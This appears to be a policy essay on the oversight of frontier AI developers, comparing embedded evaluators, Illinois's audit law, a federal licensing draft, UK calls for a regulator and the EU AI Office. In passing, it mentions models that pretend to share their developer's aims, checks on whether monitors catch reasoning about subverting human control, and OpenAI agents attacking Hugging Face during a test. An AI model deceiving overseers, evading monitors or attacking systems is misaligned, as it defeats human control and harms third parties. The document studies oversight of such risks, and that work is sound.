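OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is another research group that evaluates models, and Goodfire makes software for inspecting a model's internal workings. Apollo's agreement is the most fully described. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and write two reports. The team will test several claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting human control and that monitors would detect a model that reasoned about doing so.

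| | What evaluators requested | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like that of an employee studying the same questions | Like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Staff | Private interviews | Employees may treat METR as colleagues | OpenAI selects whom Apollo may interview |
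| Publication | Evaluators control their findings | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports; remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Evaluators disclose them | Narrow categories, open to public dispute | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |

The rule about what staff tell Apollo is the weakest part of OpenAI's terms. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so the company cannot suppress the matter silently. But the engineer has no confidential way to inform the public, and OpenAI chose which engineer Apollo spoke to.

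OpenAI's other agreements differ. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

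OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible and praised the choice of partners, but pointed out that the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so better terms may follow, but the accord gives nobody grounds to demand them.

### Choosing the evaluator

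Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. This matters less now than it would if more organisations had the skills to do the work. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and few accounting firms could offer that yet.

Some critics think the pool of evaluators is too close to the companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others argue that METR is not truly independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the same AI safety movement. Shared beliefs could lead an evaluator to accept an assumption that someone outside that movement would question. But METR's published record gives some evidence of independence. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it greater access five months later.

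The small pool of outside evaluators also means that few others will have seen enough to correct METR if it makes a mistake. In the autumn of 2026, METR, with fewer than 50 staff, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, tested OpenAI's monitoring and placed six people inside Anthropic.

### Who pays

METR refuses fees from the companies it evaluates, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It loses no revenue from a company by reporting unfavourably on it, and its donors presumably want it to find problems. But donors can lose interest, and a donor-funded group may not be able to examine every developer every year.

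Under Anthropic's own requirements, an evaluator should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of Faculty's work, citing the work's urgency. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, as noted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore does not meet the standard evaluators have argued for in an open letter, that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses.

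Faculty's engineers will not necessarily hide what they find. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. But a critical report could embarrass one of Accenture's business partners, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a mild report reflected good safeguards or reluctance to offend a partner. Anthropic itself says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. Licensed auditors, the subject of the next section, would face the same problem if the companies they audited paid them.

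### Who controls the text

Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, three weeks after Amodei had written in his essay that evaluators should be free from that kind of control. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October, and its scheme followed a week later.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it sought approval only over the redaction of confidential information, not over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

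Their fear of leaks is reasonable, because a person who has worked inside two competing companies could unintentionally carry one's training methods to the other. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes safeguards such as software that lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. But METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

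However, some of the proposed remedies would damage the evaluators' work. The companies discussed having their own employees observe embedded evaluators, which would make candid interviews almost impossible. They also discussed barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. If that ban applied to whole organisations, it would prevent studies like the *Frontier Risk Report* and leave each evaluator dependent on one developer. METR's internal separation protects secrets with less harm to the evaluations.

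Confidential information can also be evidence of danger. The way a company rewarded a model in training, for example, may be both a trade secret and the reason the model lies. The right to dispute a redaction publicly helps, because readers learn that something is missing. But they still cannot judge who is right, and Anthropic's scheme, as described so far, has no neutral party to settle the dispute.

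### Who can end the arrangement

The companies admit evaluators voluntarily, and no law requires them to invite an evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More funding cannot fully solve this, because METR would have nothing to investigate if developers stopped admitting it, however large its income.

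An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

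Outsiders cannot yet tell which version is right. Both may be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. Either way, the remaining staff have a reason to be careful. Private interviews and protection from retaliation would help evaluators more than another desk or a faster computer. OpenAI's published terms for Apollo include no private interviews.

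### What evaluators owe a legislature

METR accounts for its conduct in several ways. It reports to its donors on how it has used their money, and its board can presumably dismiss its leaders. The law requires it to submit a tax filing to the Internal Revenue Service, but the filing covers finances and reveals little about whether METR asked a developer the right questions. METR voluntarily disclosed its security breaches and its compromises over the Hugging Face report.

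METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The testimony informed senators about the behaviour of AI agents and the companies rather than METR's own work. No statute requires METR to return each year and explain which models it examined, which findings it agreed to leave out or why it accepted a company's terms. Nor does any statute require this of Apollo, SecureBio, Redwood or Faculty.

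A legislative committee could summon any of these evaluators, but it would need to know what to ask. Confidentiality agreements would make witnesses cautious, and an evaluator that revealed a developer's secrets under compulsion might find other developers less willing to give it access. If an evaluator did its job badly, a legislature could criticise it in public but could not dismiss it, cut its budget or change its mandate. In Bovens's terms, evaluators have more enforceable obligations to the companies they examine than to any elected forum.

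Defenders can reply that newspapers and universities don't have to report to Parliament each year either, and that independence from politicians is part of an evaluator's value. This argument is strong while evaluators only inform the public, but weaker once a government accepts their involvement as a reason not to regulate, because the public then relies on a private body whose terms of reference it has never seen in full. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

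## The case for audits required by law

The law requires banks to admit examiners, and supporters of compulsory audits want a similar obligation for AI developers. Most of them would give the work to private specialists rather than government inspectors. Few legislators can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but they can require every large developer to hire an independent auditor, and specify in advance what the auditor examines and who reads the report. A developer could then no longer stop an audit when it became uncomfortable.

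### Who wants compulsory audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, wants every frontier developer to be independently audited. It studies and promotes auditing but does not audit companies itself.

Some developers now want audits too. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that publishing safety practices was no longer enough. The company was calling for binding audits, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI has since backed the compulsory audits in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

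On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and a brake on the frontier as a whole. Under the auditing principle, government agencies or third parties they license would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. They would also attack the company's defences to see whether its secrets were safe. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use.

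Amodei also said that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and that it now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic has not yet adopted itself.

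The essay drew criticism from opposite directions. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and said in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do so. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argued that the auditors would come from a circle of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, which had just floated on the stock market. The article treats those ties as control, which is hard to reconcile with METR's public criticism of Anthropic. A licensing law would still have to address the concern about auditors' independence.

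### How the Illinois law works

Illinois's scheme is the only one of these that is certainly law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House voted 110 to 0 for the bill and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they handle ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the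 risks of using models internally.

Each year the company must also hire a third party to audit its compliance with these duties. The auditor needs experience of working with specialists in frontier safety, but does not need a licence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the result.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The act gives the auditor no express right to interview staff or test a model. Its whistleblower section protects safety employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. This looks like a serious omission after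 the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of employees who had talked to outside evaluators, though other whistleblower law may cover some of these conversations.

At the end of the audit, the auditor writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the quality of the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks to see the report, the company may still keep its redactions.

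### What an audit of a weak policy would report

Suppose a developer's framework requires a single biological test before release, a virology quiz, and treats a model as dangerous only if it scores at least 95%. A new model scores 94%. The chief executive approves the release, and the company publishes the score. A biosecurity specialist would probably object that a quiz cannot show whether the model would help a novice in a laboratory, and that the threshold is absurdly high.

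The Illinois auditor would check that the framework covers the ten subjects, that staff ran the quiz, that the score was below the threshold and that the company published the right documents on time. The auditor would then report substantial compliance and no material deviations, and might even praise the internal controls, since the company had clear rules and its staff followed them. The act requires recommendations on how to comply better, so the auditor would not have to mention the 95%. The auditor could volunteer the criticism, but the company chooses whom to hire for next year's audit.

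Suppose a stricter competitor promises five tests and an outside review, but launches its model after finishing only four of the tests. Its auditor would have to report the deviation if it was material, and the attorney general could seek a penalty, because a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. The safer of the two companies would then get the worse report and have a reason to promise less the following year. The act allows this if the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The act would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause training.

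Defenders of the Illinois approach can answer that publication itself discourages weak policies. Rivals, journalists and customers could read the 95% threshold and ridicule it, and a company that called such a policy safe might break the act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm Akerman compares the approach loosely to American securities law, under which companies disclose and the public judges. But an AI developer in Illinois writes most of the rules its auditor checks it against. A financial auditor also leaves investors to judge whether a company is a good buy, but checks its accounts against detailed accounting standards that the company did not write.

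### Licensed auditors who judge the policy too

Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a federal discussion draft from June, would have CAISI license "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). Every large developer would have to hire one to audit it twice a year. The IVO would check compliance, as in Illinois, but also assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate.

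An applicant for a licence would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date and how it would check that a developer had corrected a fault. CAISI could grant the licence only if it found the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. It would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The auditor would have a right of access to staff, systems and documents, and would have to disclose in its report any important limits on what it saw.

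If new information invalidated an earlier finding between six-monthly reports, an IVO would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have another seven days to submit its response, with the IVO's signed opinion on whether it was good enough. An IVO that thought a violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the US attorney general.

In the virology example, the IVO would have to decide whether the 95% threshold was adequate. The draft defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. The case for compulsory audits began with the idea that legislators need not judge models themselves, but under this definition a private firm would make a political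 judgement as well as a technical one. CAISI could narrow the firm's discretion by issuing regulations and by rejecting plans that weighed benefits and risks badly.

A bad finding might also have weak consequences. The draft would penalise a developer for refusing an audit, denying access, misleading CAISI or breaking its own framework. It sets no specific penalty for leaving inadequate safeguards in place after the IVO has criticised them, although CAISI could make regulations that require the developer to fix them. Amodei wants a power to block models, but the draft does not include one.

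### What became of the federal draft

The 269-page draft was split into separate bills to suit House committees. The safety provisions became the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (the FRONTIER Act), H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national requirements for model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties varying by developer size. CBS News reported that an independent organisation would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough, so the bill appears to keep the draft's test of adequacy.

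The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and might combine the bill with the others for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Most of the opposition concerns state law. The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the audit reports and could sue developers themselves.

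If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, large developers would have needed their first federal audits by December 2027, a month before the Illinois duty begins. Illinois could not have enforced its own audits until the end of 2029. The federal audits would expire at the same point, after four or five rounds, unless Congress renewed them. Supporters of a single national rule would see the federal scheme as faster and deeper than the one it replaced. Anthropic's June framework accepts that replacement only if the federal law is at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. The draft falls short of what Amodei now wants because it includes no power to block models.

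Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers of frontier models operate in all three states, so there may be less of a patchwork to replace. That is a fair description of the rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, but only Illinois requires an audit.

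The federal column below gives the terms of the June draft, some of which may have changed in the FRONTIER Act.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | The same; smaller developers have lighter duties and no routine audit |
| What is audited | Compliance with the act and with the company's own framework | Compliance, and whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
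| How often | Yearly from 2028 | Twice a year, starting within a year of enactment |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer picks and pays | The developer picks from licensed IVOs and presumably pays |
| Auditor liability | No special protection | Immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury |
| What is published | A summary and a redacted audit report | The company's framework and model reports; CAISI's summary of audit findings in aggregate |
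| What goes to the legislature | A yearly report from 2029 with anonymised incidents and suggested changes to the law | A yearly report from 2028 with anonymised incidents, suggested changes and gaps in CAISI's powers |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

The federal draft would give officials much deeper audits than Illinois requires, but the public would not see them. It exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests and does not require developers to publish them. Congress would not receive them automatically either. A committee could ask CAISI for a particular report, but it might not know which company had received a bad one. In Illinois, the yearly report to the General Assembly need not cover the audits, but legislators and the public could read redacted versions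 on the companies' websites.

Illinois's penalties are small. For the smallest company the law covers, a first fine could be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, so an embarrassing audit may matter more than the fine. Under the federal draft, daily penalties for a single continuing violation could add up to $365 million in a year.

### California's certificate and its register

Neither of two Californian bills from 2025 would require frontier developers to undergo audits. Under an early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could choose to apply. As an incentive, the certificate would help a developer defend itself in court if the certified model later injured someone or damaged property.

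Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors enrolled with a state agency, and a way for people to report an enrolled auditor's misconduct. The register would help companies and regulators find auditors, and would make it harder for a disgraced auditor to start again quietly. But enrolling is much easier than satisfying a licensing authority that one's methods work, so being registered would be weak evidence of competence.

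### Are there enough auditors, and what would they check against?

Few organisations could do this work today, and strict independence rules would shrink the field further. CAISI would have to decide whether Faculty, whose owner is a business partner of Anthropic, and METR, which uses developers' models free of charge, were independent of the AI industry. If it rejected too many organisations, it might have none left to license.

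Supporters reply that the auditing profession will not grow until companies are required to hire auditors. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, expects the act to cover only a handful of companies, so demand would be modest at first. Illinois gives auditors until 2028 to prepare and lets them bring in outside experts. I expect large accounting and consulting firms to enter the market by hiring those experts, which would solve the shortage of firms sooner than the shortage of people who understand the models.

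The lack of an agreed standard is harder to fix with time and money alone. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, where it refers to an established body of rules that frontier AI does not yet have. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same company and disagree about how many records to sample or what counts as a material deviation.

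The federal draft partly accepts this by letting each IVO propose its own methods. That could encourage better tests, and CAISI could withdraw approval from methods that had stopped working, whereas a legislature that wrote today's tests into a statute would soon have to amend it. But developers could also choose the IVO with the least demanding approved plan. CAISI would have to set minimum requirements strict enough that the choice of IVO didn't matter, which is a hard job for an agency that has run on $10 million a year in recent years. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years and allow CAISI to charge fees.

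### Clients who choose their checkers

Illinois law and the federal draft both require audits but let the developer choose its auditor. An auditor that writes a severe report may therefore lose the client, even if its fee for that report was guaranteed. The federal draft does also discourage leniency, because a lenient IVO risks losing its licence.

Financial auditing has the same weakness, and its history suggests that a legal duty to hire an auditor is not enough. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning slightly more from it for other services than for the audit, and approved accounts that concealed the company's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, and set up a board to inspect audit firms. Illinois has not adopted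 the committee or the inspection board for AI, and its ban on "financial interest" may not cover a consulting contract. Under the federal draft, CAISI would oversee the auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest, but the developer's managers could still choose the auditor.

### Who pays if the auditor is wrong

A certificate can protect a company from the consequences of its own mistakes. This objection applies most directly to the early version of SB 813, under which a family harmed by a certified model would have to overcome the certificate in court. Supporters consider the protection necessary to persuade developers to volunteer. If the certifying body's standards were high, the public would gain more from safer models than injured people lost in legal rights. Low standards would give developers legal protection in return for little work on safety.

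The federal draft protects the auditor but leaves existing common-law claims against the developer intact. A licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) could not be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and would lose if the IVO had acted consistently with its legal duties and the rules of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

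Without this immunity, the best-qualified audit firms might refuse the work, because a firm with 50 employees could not pay for a disaster that killed thousands and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. But the immunity covers carelessness as well as bad luck. An IVO that overlooked an obvious fault could lose its licence if CAISI noticed, but the people harmed by its mistake could claim nothing from it.

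## The case for a regulator answerable to parliament

An auditor can report that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, but neither the Illinois law nor the federal draft lets anyone block a release for that reason. In the autumn of 2026, two committees of the UK Parliament called for a public regulator. One of them, the Commons business committee, wants the regulator to be able to halt training and releases, and wants elected ministers to decide how much risk the country accepts.

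### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out on 18 November, five weeks after a hearing with AI companies, their former employees and officials. Its Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members found ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. Ministers have not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No law gives a public body access to models.
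3. Nobody independent has to verify a developer's safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and a company's internal use of its models are too weak.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. Developers need not report incidents.
7. No public body can restrict or halt unsafe deployment.
8. Releases that nobody can reverse have too few safeguards.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate routes to redress.
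10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Irreversible release is mainly a concern with open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for anyone to copy. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran on servers the company controlled, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

To close these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the regulator could require outside checks of developers' safety claims. It could also halt dangerous training runs and tests, hold back or ban releases, and shut down services with uncontrollable risks. Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to substantiate their claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's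 abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

The power over testing is important. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an internal test, and a regulator that could act only on applications for release could not have intervened.

The committee does not expect a regulator to be enough, so it also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, new criminal offences for misuse and an international convention. The general duty would cover dangers that nobody had foreseen when Parliament passed the act, but companies could find it hard to know in advance what it required.

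MPs also argue on economic grounds that people won't adopt AI they do not trust. They calculate from OECD estimates that AI could leave Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure uses the top of the OECD's range, and the gain at the bottom would be less than a third as large. These are estimates of what AI might add, and they don't show whether a safety regulator would make businesses adopt it faster.

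### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

At present each developer sets its own risk limit. The committee objects that the public bears much of the risk but has no say in it. A scientist can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but whether the benefits justify that risk is a political question. The committee would therefore have ministers set the limit and answer to Parliament for it, AISI supply evidence, and the regulator enforce the limit.

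Suppose ministers banned companies from releasing any model that gave a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus. AISI would measure how much better novices performed with a new model than without it. If the improvement was too large, the regulator would order the company to delay the release. MPs could question the minister if they thought the limit too loose, or the regulator if they thought the order came too late. With a published limit, the peers who debated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June could have asked whether either model exceeded it.

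The division is less clear in practice, because somebody has to define "substantial". If AISI chooses the test and the passing score, unelected scientists will decide much of the policy. A numerical limit, such as the one-in-ten-million yearly probability in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, would look more precise, but no existing test can measure a probability that small. Ministers would therefore have to publish their reasons for treating a particular test result as evidence that a model was within the limit.

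ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Under the bill, the Secretary of State would prescribe precautions for developers, but only after laying a "precautionary assessment" before Parliament. The assessment would describe the dangers, how each precaution reduces them, and the evidence that the precautions are adequate and no stricter than necessary. The minister would have to review it at least every six months.

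The rest of the bill is far more drastic than anything the Commons committee proposes. It would ban the development of superintelligence. Individuals could face up to life imprisonment, and companies could face penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The bill treats work designed to make a model materially better at autonomous hacking as a step towards superintelligence, so it could cover a firm that trains a model to test its clients' defences. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But a government could adopt the precautionary assessment without the ban.

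The regulator would also need to be accountable to somebody. At an earlier hearing, recorded by UK Parliament, a questioner asked to whom an AI "super regulator" would be accountable. British regulators commonly send annual reports to Parliament and give evidence to select committees, while ministers stay out of individual cases. Keeping ministers out protects companies from political favouritism, but it also lets a minister blame the regulator for a bad outcome while the regulator blames a limit the minister set. An act would have to state what the minister and the regulator are each accountable for.

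### A regulator for all AI

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House. The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The report starts from harms that are already happening, such as AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, or flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Developers can often pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are less able to find or fix faults.

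This committee also wants an AI bill, with stricter duties for riskier systems and bans on some uses. High-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). A single independent statutory body would set codes of practice, monitor harms, receive complaints and punish companies, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

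A single regulator would be easier for the public to find. Someone turned down for a job by an algorithm may not know whether to complain to the data protection regulator, the equality regulator or neither. A single regulator could also trace a fault in one frontier model through all the products built on it. But Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a central body could lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services, and could impose the same rules on all of them. A body that receives thousands of complaints about recruitment software might also give too little attention to a frontier AI catastrophe that has not happened yet.

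### Whether the testers should also enforce

ControlAI has also proposed making AISI itself an independent regulator of frontier models, with authority to enforce safety standards.

Giving AISI enforcement powers would put them in the body that already has the expertise. A second body would have to compete with AISI and the companies for the same few specialists, or rely on AISI to explain every result. With these powers, AISI's testers could demand the missing training records and delay a release the same day, without first persuading another organisation that the problem was serious.

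The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues against giving AISI regulatory powers, because they would undermine its position as a trusted technical body. The paper instead recommends a statute to protect AISI's independence. Its model is the National Data Guardian, who is independent by law and advises on the use of health data, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers.

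Making AISI an enforcer would also affect its research. A company facing a ban would challenge the test behind it, so AISI's researchers would spend time defending their methods in court and might prefer tests that are easy to defend over tests that could reveal something new. An enforcer that had approved a model might be slow to publish evidence that the approval was a mistake. If AISI stayed separate, Parliament could use its evidence to judge whether the regulator was doing its job.

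Separating AISI from the regulator would not fully preserve companies' candour, however. The Commons committee wants AISI's evidence to inform the limits that the regulator enforces, and developers would notice that their information was reaching the regulator. Parliament could forbid AISI to pass on what companies volunteer, as the American House bill does for CAISSI, but then the regulator might be unable to act on a danger that government scientists already knew about. I think Parliament should let AISI share evidence of serious danger, even though companies will be more guarded, because it would be hard to justify a regulator that learned of such a danger only after an accident.

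### Europe's AI Office

The European Union has already put testing and enforcement in one place, the AI Office. The office is part of the European Commission, which has had power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

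Enforcement normally begins with the Commission asking a company for information, stating why it needs it and by when. A company can be fined for a misleading answer alone. If the answers don't settle whether the company is complying, or if there may be a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary and with help from outside experts. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice.

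The AI Office gets much of its routine information through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories send the office a report on each model with systemic risk, generally by the time they put it on the market. The report describes the tests and safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the act.

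This arrangement differs in two ways from what the Commons committee wants. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and although the AI Office can dispute them, no elected minister has set a limit in advance. The AI Office also does not approve models before launch, so a company that has sent its report can release the model and address the Office's doubts afterwards.

The act gives independent scientists a formal role, which AISI does not. A scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert can lead to an evaluation, and officials who decide not to act on it cannot claim that they were not warned. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

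The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI. So although Europe has much stronger powers than Britain, it probably has fewer people who can test a frontier model in depth.

The AI Act also requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and investigations. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Without such rules, companies would resist handing over anything valuable. But the rules also usually prevent outsiders from learning whether a model report satisfied the AI Office, and early deletion could make it harder to establish what officials knew before an accident.

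The EU's powers also depend on a developer wanting to sell in Europe. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 a month after enforcement began, and AISI's director wrote that the company gave no organisation outside the United States access for testing. If that is right, the AI Office had no access either. The act applies mainly when a company places a model on the European market, so it offers little help with a model that only selected partners elsewhere can use.

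### Whether a statute would work

Ludlam and colleagues point out that an AI act would take time to draft and implement, while companies update their models continually. Assumptions can also date quickly. In its 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute argued that frontier systems posed limited cyber risks, which did not yet justify restrictive rules. Two years later OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could attack well-defended systems without human help.

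The usual answer is to put the main duties in the act and leave thresholds and test methods to ministers or the regulator, who can change them faster. But this weakens the parliamentary control that justified the regulator. MPs can normally approve or reject a minister's regulations but cannot amend them, and some regulations take effect without a vote. A duty to lay the evidence for each change before Parliament would at least help members understand what they were voting on.

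When legislation is slow, governments can still regulate AI through existing laws. In June, American officials used export law designed for other purposes to stop Anthropic's models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call the accumulation of such improvised measures "regulatory debt" and want Congress to create an expert agency instead. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who describe regulation by presidents as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making.

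Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested another way to keep up: a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman and Musk praised the idea. Such a body could rewrite its rules faster than a legislature and draw on the companies' experts. But unless a public authority supervised it closely, the industry would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

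The worry about candid cooperation is harder to dismiss, because companies gave AISI early models and told METR about embarrassing incidents without any legal duty to do so. The Commons committee replies that AISI's voluntary arrangements do not guarantee access or action when a company disagrees with the public testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) likewise judge in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's present model, which centres on early access, has been under threat.

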